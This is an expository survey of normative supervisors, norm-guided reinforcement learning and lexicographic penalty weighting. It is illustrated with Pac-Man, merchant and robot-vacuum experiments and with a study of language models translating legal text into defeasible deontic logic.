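In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached a prover for this logic, called SPINdle, to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Their *normative supervisor* sits between the part of the program that reads the game and the policy that picks a move. Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3), a frightened ghost is directly north of him at (2,4), and no walls are nearby. The supervisor goes through the following cycle:

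1. It translates the state into facts: Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position, and the ghost's fright.
2. It adds the norms, along with constitutive norms for the current position. A ghost counts as within range of a move if it is at most one cell from where the move would take Pac-Man, because the ghost moves too.
3. It runs the prover. North is forbidden because it leads into the ghost's cell. Stopping is forbidden as well, because the ghost is one cell away.
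4. It passes the remaining moves (south, east and west) to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q.

When every move is forbidden, the supervisor takes the moves one at a time, adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, and runs the prover again. The move's score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that were defeated, and the policy chooses among the moves with the best score. The supervisor also saves a report of the state so a person can later see why the violation happened.

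This is fast enough for a game. In their 2022 follow-up paper on enforcing ethical goals, Neufeld and colleagues found that, on average, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds per run and the search for a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds.

### Pac-Man under supervision

The table gives the main results of the two papers for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts. Each 2021 test ran for 100 games, and each 2022 test ran for 1,000.

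| Year | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| 2021 | vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 / 0 |
| 2021 | vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| 2022 | none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| 2022 | vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| 2022 | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 / 0.79 |
| 2022 | vegan, no power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 / 0 |

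The supervisor removed nearly all the ghost-eating without making Pac-Man lose more games. The vegan agent ate no ghosts in the 2021 test, but in the longer test it ate 43, or about four per 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues found from the supervisor's reports that nearly all of these violations happened when Pac-Man was caught between two frightened ghosts, and one happened when a ghost cornered him in a dead end.

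The one blue ghost that the vegetarian Pac-Man ate in 2021 is a different case. Pac-Man and the ghost entered a cell containing a power pellet in the same move. The ghost was not yet frightened when the supervisor checked the move, so the ban did not apply, but it was frightened by the time they collided.

One way to prevent forced violations is to forbid the situations that lead to them. The last row of the table shows what happened when Pac-Man was forbidden to enter the cells with the power pellets, which he doesn't need in order to win. He ate no ghosts and lost most of his games. The policy had been trained without the new rule, so it kept recommending the forbidden cell. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best was often to stand still, and Pac-Man stayed there until a ghost ate him.

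The supervisor could also handle secondary duties. In a position where every move broke the vegan rule, Neufeld and colleagues added a duty to stand still while eating a ghost, and the supervisor then returned only the move "stop". In their other 2022 paper, on safe reinforcement learning, the supervised merchant surrendered its goods in the first dangerous area and stayed out of the second. Neither of the temporal formulas tested in that paper had produced this result.

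### Charging the agent during training

A filter on a trained agent acts too late to change the agent's plans. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and must then turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. If the car had planned its route with the rule from the start, it would have gone another way.

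*Norm-guided reinforcement learning*, which the same 2022 paper introduced, therefore uses the prover during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the prover shows that its action is forbidden, and no penalty otherwise. It learns one Q-function for these penalties and another for its ordinary rewards. It can then combine the two in a weighted sum or give the penalties strict priority.

The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every value in the first Q-function and leaves the best actions unchanged. This is enough for strict priority, but a weighted sum depends on the product of the weight and the penalty, which must still be large enough. The paper cites a proof that a suitable weight exists if some policy is best for compliance from every state.

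Neufeld tested the method on a maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The weighted sum and strict priority led to the same policy.

| Penalties in training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
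| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties reduced violations by five sixths. The filter alone eliminated them but made the agent play very badly. With both, the agent won most often and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, in a collision at the power pellet like the one in 2021.

The full-sized maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. With a weighted sum, Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games under penalties alone, 43 under the filter alone, and 21 under both. With strict priority, he never left his starting position, where he could not break any rule. The merchant had become inactive in the same way when it circled near its home.

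The agent's features caused another failure. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the prover applied it at once, but the agent behaved as before because its features did not distinguish blue ghosts from orange ones. With separate features for the two colours, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

### Why one yes-or-no charge is not enough

The penalty has only two values, and this causes trouble with conflicts and with contrary-to-duty obligations.

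When two norms conflict and one is superior, the prover derives only the stronger duty, so an agent that fulfils it incurs no penalty for breaking the weaker one. That seems right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but less right for an agent that brought the conflict on itself. Neufeld suggests that such an agent should perhaps receive a smaller penalty, so that it learns to avoid the situation.

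Contrary-to-duty obligations are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent ought to do a, and ought to do b if it does not do a. In a state where a is impossible and the agent can choose only b or c, it should choose b. But the theory also contains rules that limit the agent to one action at a time, so the duty to do a makes both b and c forbidden. Both get the same penalty, so the agent picks whichever earns more reward.

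Neufeld confirmed this in the 2024 paper using the pacifist merchant. When trained with yes-or-no penalties, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area. In the first, where a violation was inevitable, it fought the bandits instead of surrendering its goods, because both actions had the same penalty and fighting saved the goods.

The old definition, which counted an action as a violation if the prover showed it to be forbidden, had another weakness. Suppose the merchant must negotiate when attacked, and can do so by unloading its goods or by singing. Neither action is obligatory, because the other would also fulfil the duty. But the earlier encoding turned the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing, each of which forbade the other action.

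### Counting violations

Neufeld repaired both defects in 2024 by changing the definition. A violation now occurs when the prover can show that something is obligatory but cannot show that it is the case. For a given state and action, the number of violations comes from a short algorithm:

1. Take the state's labels as facts, and add the negation of every label that is absent.
2. Add the action as a fact.
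3. Run the prover once on these facts and the norms.
4. Go through every literal, that is, every proposition and its negation. Add 1 to the count if the literal is provably obligatory but not provably true.

Suppose the merchant is in a dangerous area and under attack. It ought not to be in danger, and it ought to negotiate. If it fights, it fulfills neither duty, so the violation count is 2. If it unloads or sings, the prover derives that it negotiates, so the count is 1.

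The agent now keeps the actions with the best long-term value for compliance, narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and then picks the one with the highest ordinary reward. With this change, the merchant surrendered its goods in the first area and avoided the second. On another map, avoiding the second area meant having to pass through two more later, so the merchant chose to enter it and broke the rule fewer times overall.

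The repair is only partial, because the long-term value still comes from the yes-or-no penalty. This value reflects the expected number of *steps* with a violation, so a step that breaks three norms counts the same as a step that breaks one. Suppose one route has a single step that breaks three norms and another has two steps that each break one. Discounting aside, the agent takes the first route and commits three violations instead of two. The count of immediate violations only breaks ties, so it cannot prevent this.

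The two actions may not even tie. If surrendering kept the merchant in the dangerous area one step longer than fighting, fighting would have the better long-term value, and the merchant would fight. A simple remedy for the first problem, which Neufeld does not test, would be to use the violation count as the penalty during training, so that the penalty is 2 for fighting and 1 for surrendering. The long-term value would then reflect the expected number of violations, and the two actions would no longer be tied.

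The count is also a suitable cost for a budget. It is never negative, and permissions take effect inside the proof, before anything is counted, so no refunds are needed. The count merges all the norms into one total, but the algorithm checks each literal separately, so a designer who wanted separate budgets could count each literal separately. Two laws that forbid the same act would still share a budget, because they share a literal and breaking both counts once.

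### Running the prover in advance

Calling a theorem prover at every step of training is slow and often repeats work, because the verdict depends only on the labels and the action. Neufeld therefore computes all the verdicts before training and stores them in a table, the *normative filter*. The program goes through every combination of the labels that the norms mention, pairs it with every action, and stores the number of violations for each pair.

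For the pacifist merchant, the table took 484 milliseconds to build. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 20.85 milliseconds instead of 4,541.65, and across all the tests training time fell by an average of 99.54 percent. On these figures, it takes about 330 episodes to save as much time as the table took to build.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional label. The pacifist norms mention only two state labels, at_danger and attacked, which makes four combinations for each action. Twenty labels would make about a million. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average in the Pac-Man tests. At that speed, twenty labels would take about 19 minutes per action, and thirty would take nearly two weeks.

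In their 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues turn norms into a temporal formula with a program that works in a similar way. It marks a combination of labels as bad if something is obligatory but not provable, and the formula states that the agent never enters a state with a bad combination. A second pass adds the actions. If an action would fulfil the obligation in a bad state, the program no longer marks the state as bad and requires the action there. If an action would break a norm in an otherwise harmless state, the program forbids the action there.

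This earlier program goes through every combination of the labels in the environment, not just the labels in the norms. The merchant's world has 29 labels, which gives about 537 million combinations. The formula is also limited by its language, which cannot refer to actions directly and loses contrary-to-duty obligations.

The published formula also mishandles some permissions because it lists only the true labels in each bad combination. Suppose vehicles may not be in the park, except in an emergency. The combination with in_park alone is bad, so the formula contains □¬in_park. An ambulance in the park during an emergency makes this false, although the prover would find no violation. Listing the absent labels too, as in □¬(in_park ∧ ¬emergency), fixes the flaw. The wood experiments did not reveal the flaw because their exception depends on a label being absent. The normative filter avoids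 it by looking up the exact combination.

### Judges that argue

A superiority relation presupposes that someone has decided which rule is stronger, but a taxi company and the police may disagree about this. Alcaraz replaces the prover with a judge that lets the parties argue. Each party supplies arguments, the facts that activate them, and a list of which arguments attack which. The norm is one of the arguments.

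In one example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm. The police argue that there is a parking spot nearby, which attacks the company's argument. The judge first accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects the arguments they attack. Once it has rejected all of an argument's attackers, it accepts that argument too, and it continues until nothing changes. Here it accepts the police's argument and rejects the company's, so the norm applies again. Because the taxi has stopped, the judge registers a violation and sends a signal of −1.

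If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can decide which argument prevails. If the norm's status is still undecided, the judge drops the norm and registers no violation against the agent.

The agent learns from these signals much as in norm-guided reinforcement learning. When episodes have a fixed end, Alcaraz advises against discounting future violations, so that distant but inevitable ones keep their full weight. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms, the agent soon learned to avoid violations while earning close to the highest reward. The judge isn't needed after training, so the parties can keep their arguments private and reconnect them if an accident needs investigating.

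The supervisor counts a move that might end in eating a ghost as eating it, whereas the judge evaluates only the resulting state. If the chance of eating the ghost is one in four, the move has a cost of 1 under the supervisor and an average cost of 0.25 under the judge. A budget that limits the expected number of violations needs the judge's figure. The supervisor's figure would be appropriate if running the risk were itself the offence, as with dangerous driving.

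Learned Q-values are never exact, so an agent that gives compliance strict priority may discard a far more rewarding action because its compliance value is 0.998 instead of 0.999. Alcaraz therefore offers a variant with a tolerance δ, in which the agent keeps an action if its expected violations exceed the minimum by no more than δ. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under strict priority the agent selects the first, and with a tolerance of 0.3 it selects the second. Like the threshold in Neufeld's selection rule, the tolerance applies to each decision separately, so over ten decisions it could add up to three expected violations.

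### From legal text to rules

All these methods need someone to write the rules. By one estimate, an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of legislation a day. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested whether language models can write the rules instead. They split the customer complaints section of an Australian telecommunications code into short passages and gave the models instructions with three worked examples. They then compared the output with 52 rules written by experts.

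GPT-4o gave the most balanced result after additional training on 44 other passages. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, for a precision of 80 percent and coverage of 69 percent of the experts' rules. Without the additional training, but with all the passages in one prompt, GPT-4o reached the highest precision, 80.6 percent, but covered only 56 percent of the experts' rules. The type of each rule (obligation, prohibition or permission) was always correct. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so results at least this good are possible now.

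The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. For one passage, the experts wrote three rules, while the models typically wrote six that were more detailed, and the extra rules counted as errors. Experts also disagree with each other. In an experiment that Horner and colleagues cite, three experienced coders independently translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3 percent of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 percent.

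For an agent that is penalized for violations, the kind of error matters more than the percentage. The agent can break a prohibition without penalty if the translation omits it, and is penalized for lawful conduct if the translation omits an exception. The telecommunications code allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models correctly made compliance with those clauses a condition of the permission, but they used a different term when translating the clauses themselves, so nothing in the resulting theory could establish the condition. The prover would never apply that part of the permission, and an agent that had complied with the other clauses would still be penalized for closing the complaint without the customer's consent.

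### Deadlines and foresight

The main advantage of the logic over automata is that the prover works out how separate rules interact. But it has no memory and evaluates one state and one action at a time, so at sundown it cannot determine whether the merchant has been to the market. Neufeld notes that the supervisor cannot accommodate obligations that extend over time.

A designer can supply the missing fact by hand. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues did so for a Pac-Man who must not eat ghosts but may eat as many as he likes once he has broken the rule. The supervisor stored the first violation and added it to the facts in every later state. In 1,000 games Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. The plain vegan rule, which lacks this exception, led to 43 violations, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12. The paper nevertheless calls the increase significant and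 suggests that the rewards from permitted ghosts had drawn the agent into situations where it could not comply.

A stored fact of this kind is equivalent to an automaton's state, so tracking the merchant's deadline this way amounts to building the product MDP again. Combining the two methods may be simpler. At each step, the prover could derive whether an act counts as deforestation or whether a delay is excused, and an automaton could read these conclusions as labels and track the deadline.

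Foresight also has to come from outside the logic. The logic can establish that entering a corridor is allowed now, but not that two ghosts will probably close it off. Neufeld and colleagues tried to compensate with extra rules against dangerous places, and concluded that an agent would need some way of planning ahead. The merchant that entered one dangerous area to avoid two later ones did look ahead, but it did so using its learned Q-function, since the prover only identified what each move would violate at that step.

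## Conflicting norms and the size of penalties

Each violation automaton counts violations of its own norm regardless of the others, so an agent facing two conflicting norms incurs a penalty whatever it does. A theorem prover instead uses a ranking of rules, which the automata lack, to drop the weaker duty.

The merchant's norms conflict if it must reach the market before sundown and must also stay out of dangerous areas, because every road to the market passes through one. It can either stay at home and miss the deadline or set out and enter a dangerous area. No policy minimizes violations of both norms, so none is maximally compliant. Adding the two violation counts doesn't avoid the problem, because the sum treats one missed deadline as exactly as bad as one step in danger. Someone has to either assign weights, by deciding how many steps in danger a missed deadline is worth, or impose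 an order, by ruling that no number of steps in danger outweighs the deadline.

### A robot that suspends its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, chose weights by hand. Their agent is a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person and has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people who are speaking | 5 |
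| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

Each norm is a temporal formula with its own automaton. Earlier planning methods maximized the probability of making all the formulas true. That fails here because the person keeps making messes. The probability that the rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does, so all policies tie.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore also let the robot choose, at every step, whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the step, and the robot incurs the norm's weight as a cost. A planner then finds the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost, using a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

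In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot evaporates after three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits. In another, there is broken glass on the floor, and the person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot cleans it up and accepts the damage.

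In the last scenario the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person may be on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected cost of 3.96. Leaving the glass there forever costs 1 per step, or 100 in total after discounting. Together these costs come to 103.96, which is less than the 200 for damage, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans the floor.

This last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. If the norms stay the same but γ is 0.995, a floor that stays dirty forever carries a penalty of 200 instead of 100. The total penalty for warning and leaving the glass is then about 204, so the robot should clean up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

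Their planner requires the transition probabilities in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each physical action has 16 versions, one for every combination of kept and suspended norms. The planner does not use ordinary rewards, although a designer could use them to choose among the lowest-cost policies.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

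In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues replaced hand-picked weights with a ranking. Their *ordered normative restraining bolt* ranks violation specifications by importance, with the agent's ordinary reward always last. The aim is to find a policy that is best under this lexicographic order. Such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict, because the selection takes one norm at a time and each stage keeps the best policies from a set that is never empty.

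An agent that learns from a single sum of rewards and penalties still needs numbers that lead it to this policy. The program finds them in three stages:

1. *Convex hull value iteration* finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of positive penalty weights. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best achievable return. This version stores a set of vectors, each with one entry per norm and one for the reward. It discards any vector that no choice of weights would make the best.
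2. The program picks the vector that is best under the ranking.
3. A *linear program*, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, finds the smallest penalties that make the chosen policy beat all the others.

If w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1) lists the penalty weights and the weight of the reward, the linear program is

minimise r₁ + … + r_N subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other policy on the list.

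Here V is a vector containing a policy's negated expected violation counts and its expected reward. V* is this vector for the chosen policy, and ε is a small positive margin.

The agent then trains by Q-learning with these penalties. Computing the weights requires a model even though the training does not, because value iteration needs the transition probabilities.

The merchant's deadline ranked above the ban on being in dangerous areas. The program returned penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for being in a dangerous area. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market before sundown, and avoided the second area even though the road through it was richer.

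### Why the more important norm can have the smaller penalty

The higher-ranked norm has the lower penalty, which may seem odd. Neufeld and colleagues do not comment on this, but an invented example with three policies and no discounting shows how it can happen.

| Policy | Earnings | Deadlines missed | Entries into danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safer road | 30 | 0 | 1 |
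| Richer road | 80 | 0 | 2 |

If the deadline ranks first and danger second, the safer road is the right choice. Let m be the penalty for missing the deadline and d the penalty for entering danger. The safer road beats the richer one if 30 − d > 80 − 2d, so d must exceed 50. It beats staying at home if 30 − d > −m, so m must exceed d − 30. The smallest penalties that work are just above 50 for danger and just above 20 for the deadline.

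The danger penalty has to outweigh the 50 points that the richer road adds. The deadline penalty needs to add less incentive, because the merchant already earns 30 points by going to the market. A penalty's weight measures how much incentive the agent needs beyond those it already has, not how important the norm is. If the danger norm ranked first instead, the smallest sufficient danger penalty would fall to just above 40, with a deadline penalty close to zero.

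Raising a penalty as a precaution can therefore make the outcome worse. Penalties of 22 for the deadline and 51 for danger produce the right order in this example. If the designer doubles the danger penalty to 102, the safer road is worth −72 and staying at home −22, so the merchant stays at home and breaks the more important norm.

Research on automated driving has found the same thing outside reinforcement learning. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied planners that rank safety rules above traffic law and traffic law above comfort. Designers commonly give these tiers steeply falling weights, such as 100, 10 and 1. In nine of the eleven types of traffic scene for which the researchers could calibrate weights, the weights that reproduced the ranking were nearly equal. The usual weights failed mainly on comfort, which needed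 a weight of at least about 89 where the scenes constrained the weights, while the usual scheme supplied 10. The paper concludes that "priority is determined by membership, not magnitude", meaning that a set of weights works if it lies in the region that makes the right plan optimal, however the weights compare with one another.

The region of valid weights also changes in the driving planner, which solves a new problem many times a second. Weights that were valid for one problem were typically invalid for the next. The merchant's whole journey is a single decision problem, so its weights should stay valid as long as the map and the rewards stay the same.

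A planner can avoid weights by solving one optimisation problem per rank, as *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains. Each solution becomes a constraint on the next problem, which makes later problems harder. In the prototypes that Hajieghrary and colleagues tested, solving a single weighted problem was about six times as fast as solving the sequence.

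### The cost of computing weights

Neufeld and colleagues also computed weights for the "pacifist" merchant, which must stay out of danger and surrender its goods if bandits attack it there. They again made the merchant move towards the market, so the two norms did not conflict and their order did not matter. The program returned 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for failing to surrender. The penalties they had chosen by hand in 2024, 5 and 120, were nearly twice as large.

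The ban on danger is the same norm in both cases, but its weight is 57.5 in one and 2.9 in the other. The duty to surrender probably explains most of the difference. A merchant that must hand over its goods gains little from a dangerous road, so a small extra penalty is enough to deter it. Because the weight of 2.9 is positive, it suggests that the pacifist merchant might not avoid the second dangerous area without a penalty for danger. This is not conclusive, because the linear program minimises the sum of the penalties and may have raised one slightly to lower the other.

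Computing the weights for two norms on a small map, the deadline and the danger ban, took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor, with up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the list equals the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 10⁶⁰ for four actions and 100 states. The list is usually much shorter, but Neufeld and colleagues considered the method infeasible for Pac-Man.

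### Suspending a norm

The separate Q-functions make it possible to change the norms after training. The agent picks the action that maximises

Q(s,a) + r₁f₁(t)Q₁(s,a) + … + r_N f_N(t)Q_N(s,a),

where Qᵢ is the expected discounted number of future violations of norm i, with a minus sign, and fᵢ(t) is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 while it is suspended. The merchant whose permission to cut wood began only after 15 steps used this rule. A change of norms may mean solving the linear program again, but the expensive list of policies stays valid.

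The method has a limitation that this test could not reveal. The Q-values were learned on the assumption that the agent follows its original policy, with all the norms in force, from the next step on. This could cause a problem if a designer suspends the ban on danger and the richer road crosses three dangerous cells before it reaches the ore. The original policy would take the shortest way out of danger after the first cell, so the Q-values for entering that cell do not include the value of the ore. The merchant may keep to the safer road although nothing forbids the other one. The problem did not arise with the wood permission because cutting a tree takes a single step. For norms that shape a whole route, the agent would need at least some further training.

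### The car that stays in the garage

A strict order has a more basic problem. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues described a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, the strict order keeps the car in the garage, however small the risk and however important the trip.

Computing the weights can still leave the car parked. Suppose a trip is worth 20 points and has a one-in-100,000 chance of ending in a collision. The smallest penalty that reproduces the strict order is then just above 2 million points, and at that penalty the car doesn't make the trip. The method has implemented the ranking correctly, but the ranking was not what the designer meant. People who say that safety comes first usually accept some risk in order to travel.

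Alcaraz's relaxed lexicographic selection, with its tolerance δ for expected violations, is one reply. The car could leave the garage with a tolerance of one in 10,000. Alcaraz tested the idea with a simulated taxi that could take a shortcut across a forbidden stretch of pavement. The taxi avoided the shortcut under a strict order, but took it and earned more when the tolerance was one violation.

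Each norm can have its own tolerance, so a designer could allow some slack for parking rules and almost none for collisions. Alcaraz also suggests a relative version, in which the tolerance is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. Under this version, adding a worse action can make a previously unacceptable one acceptable, which should not happen. In the earlier example, three actions had 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations, so a 10 percent tolerance allows up to 0.1 and rules out the second action. If the agent gains a fourth option with 5 expected violations, the tolerance rises to 0.5 and the second action becomes acceptable. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1, the second action would still be ruled out.

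### Scoring whole policies

The other reply, from the 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, is to try many sets of penalties, train an agent with each, and keep the set whose agents behave best. This requires a score for behaviour. Theirs is

ζ = E[ G/G_max ] + Σᵢ b^k(i) · E[ 1 − vᵢ/mᵢ ].

G is the reward the agent earns, and G_max is the highest possible reward. vᵢ is the number of times the agent violates norm i, and mᵢ is the most times it could. The exponent k(i) is the norm's rank, with 1 the lowest, and several norms can share a rank. When the base b is 1, all norms count equally, and as b grows, the score approaches a strict order by rank.

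The score builds on a result that Neufeld and colleagues take from Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*. Suppose several objectives have a strict order, from x₀ at the bottom to x_k at the top, and some solution is best under that order. There is then a number b₀ such that, for every b ≥ b₀, the same solution maximises

x₀ + b·x₁ + b²·x₂ + … + bᵏ·x_k.

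In the example with three roads, the penalties would be b for danger and b² for the missed deadline. The safer road is the best choice for every b above 50. With b = 10, the richer road is best, because its extra 50 points outweigh the penalty for one more entry into danger. Powers of b are a simple way to enforce an order, but they make the penalties larger than necessary. At b = 51, the deadline penalty is 2,601, although 22 would be enough.

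The result does not hold for every kind of problem. Hajieghrary and colleagues cite the same 1983 article for counterexamples in which no finite weights reproduce the order. In a simple case of this kind, an agent can choose any degree of violation v between 0 and 1 and earns √v points. A strict order requires v = 0. With a penalty of r per unit of violation, the agent maximises √v − rv, and the best choice is v = 1/(4r²), which shrinks as r grows but never reaches zero.

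This cannot happen in a finite decision process, because there are only finitely many policies to compare and the best one beats each of the others by a definite amount. It also cannot happen in linear programs. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes the equivalence as well known for them, but notes that the weights in the standard proofs depend on the particular problem. A designer therefore cannot look up b₀ for a new environment.

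Neufeld and colleagues deliberately chose b = 10, well below b₀. This is very lenient for the car. Suppose the trip earns the highest possible reward, staying at home earns nothing, and avoiding collisions is the only norm. Leaving the garage adds 1 to the score and a collision subtracts 10, so the car should accept any risk below 10 percent. To make it refuse risks above one in a million, b would have to be a million. Choosing b therefore means choosing an acceptable risk, though this is not obvious from the formula. A budget would make the limit explicit, and the penalty could then serve as a multiplier that enforces it.

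### Six sets of norms for Pac-Man

The 2026 study tested the search on a smaller Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795, which includes 800 points for eating each ghost twice. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents under six normative systems:

- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Vegetarian:** the same ban applies, but Pac-Man has permission to eat the blue ghost. (In the earlier papers, the blue ghost was the forbidden one.)
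- **Hungry:** Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Hungry vegan:** the vegan ban and the hungry deadline both apply, so they conflict.
- **Hungry vegetarian:** the permission is added, so eating a blue ghost in time satisfies everything.
- **Hungry vegan with a penalty:** the conflict remains, and Pac-Man must also stop for a turn if it eats a ghost.

They used two learning algorithms. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that estimates them. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. Each network received 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the current state of every automaton. Training took between 2.5 million and 20 million steps.

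For each normative system, the search tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using earlier results to choose the next set. Every trial trained five agents and averaged their results over 1,000 games each. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. The search needs far more computing time than the merchant's weights did, but it doesn't require a model of the game or hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

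As the penalty for breaking the vegan norm rose, violations fell and the score worsened until both levelled off. The search returned a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the value of a ghost. When the vegan and hungry norms conflicted, too high a penalty for eating ghosts made Pac-Man miss the hungry deadline more often. The researchers also checked the search on the merchant, where it found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy. This was expected, because the exact method looks for the smallest weights that work, and many larger ones work too.

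At least for this score, the penalties can be calculated without a search. Because ζ is a weighted sum, multiplying it by G_max gives the ordinary reward minus a penalty of G_max·b^k(i)/mᵢ for each violation. Apart from discounting, these are the penalties an ideal learner would need. The formula gives about 4,490 for the vegan norm and 179,500 for the hungry deadline, which ranks above the ban. The second figure is far outside the range of the search, and penalties that large could make a neural network's training unstable. In practice, the search may be useful because it finds smaller penalties with which the network learns well.

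### What the agents learned

In the final test, 20 newly trained agents for each setting played 10,000 games each. The table shows the averages per game for the algorithm used in the search.

| Normative system | Algorithm | Deadlines missed | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Permitted ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | – | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 1.90 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
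| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | – | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 1.86 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegan with a penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.10 | – | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Without norms, agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, won about 85 percent of games and scored about 1,490. They would have missed the hungry deadline in 65 percent of games with DQN and 73 percent with PPO. The vegan agents ate nearly no ghosts and still won more often. Their score of 869 is not far below 995, the most that Pac-Man can earn without eating a ghost. With PPO, the vegan agents ate even fewer ghosts, 0.005 per game, and scored 839.

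The permission worked well with DQN. The vegetarian agent ate an average of 1.90 of the two available blue ghosts per game and rarely ate an orange one. PPO broke the ban less often, eating 0.024 orange ghosts per game, but it ate only 0.73 blue ones and scored 963. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Neglecting a permission is not a violation, so the violation count makes PPO look like the better agent, although it lost about 250 points that no norm required it to give up.

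When the vegan and hungry norms conflicted, the ideal was to eat exactly one ghost, early. PPO came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6 percent of games. DQN missed the deadline in 41 percent of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in about half of its games it neither missed the deadline nor ate a ghost, which is possible only if Pac-Man never reached 100 points. Losing a game deducts 500 points, so with high enough penalties an early defeat loses fewer points than breaking either norm. DQN therefore kept its violations down by failing at its task, as the merchant did by circling its home.

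Adding the permission gave Pac-Man a way to satisfy both norms, and DQN's missed deadlines fell to 17 percent of games. PPO missed the deadline in 4.8 percent of games but ate 0.40 orange ghosts per game. With a second set of penalties, DQN did better on both norms, missing 7.8 percent of deadlines and eating 0.05 orange ghosts per game. This set scores about 103 on the study's own scale, which has a maximum of 111, while the set selected by the search scores about 92. The search averaged only five agents per trial, so it may have picked penalties whose agents happened to do well.

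The study also used the hungry vegetarian norms to test the choice of b. Raising b, which puts more weight on the hungry deadline, improved compliance with the deadline only slightly but considerably increased violations of the ban on orange ghosts. At b = 10, missing the deadline in one more game out of 20 counts the same as eating one more orange ghost in every game. Someone who considers eating ghosts a serious wrong might think even this gives the deadline too much weight.

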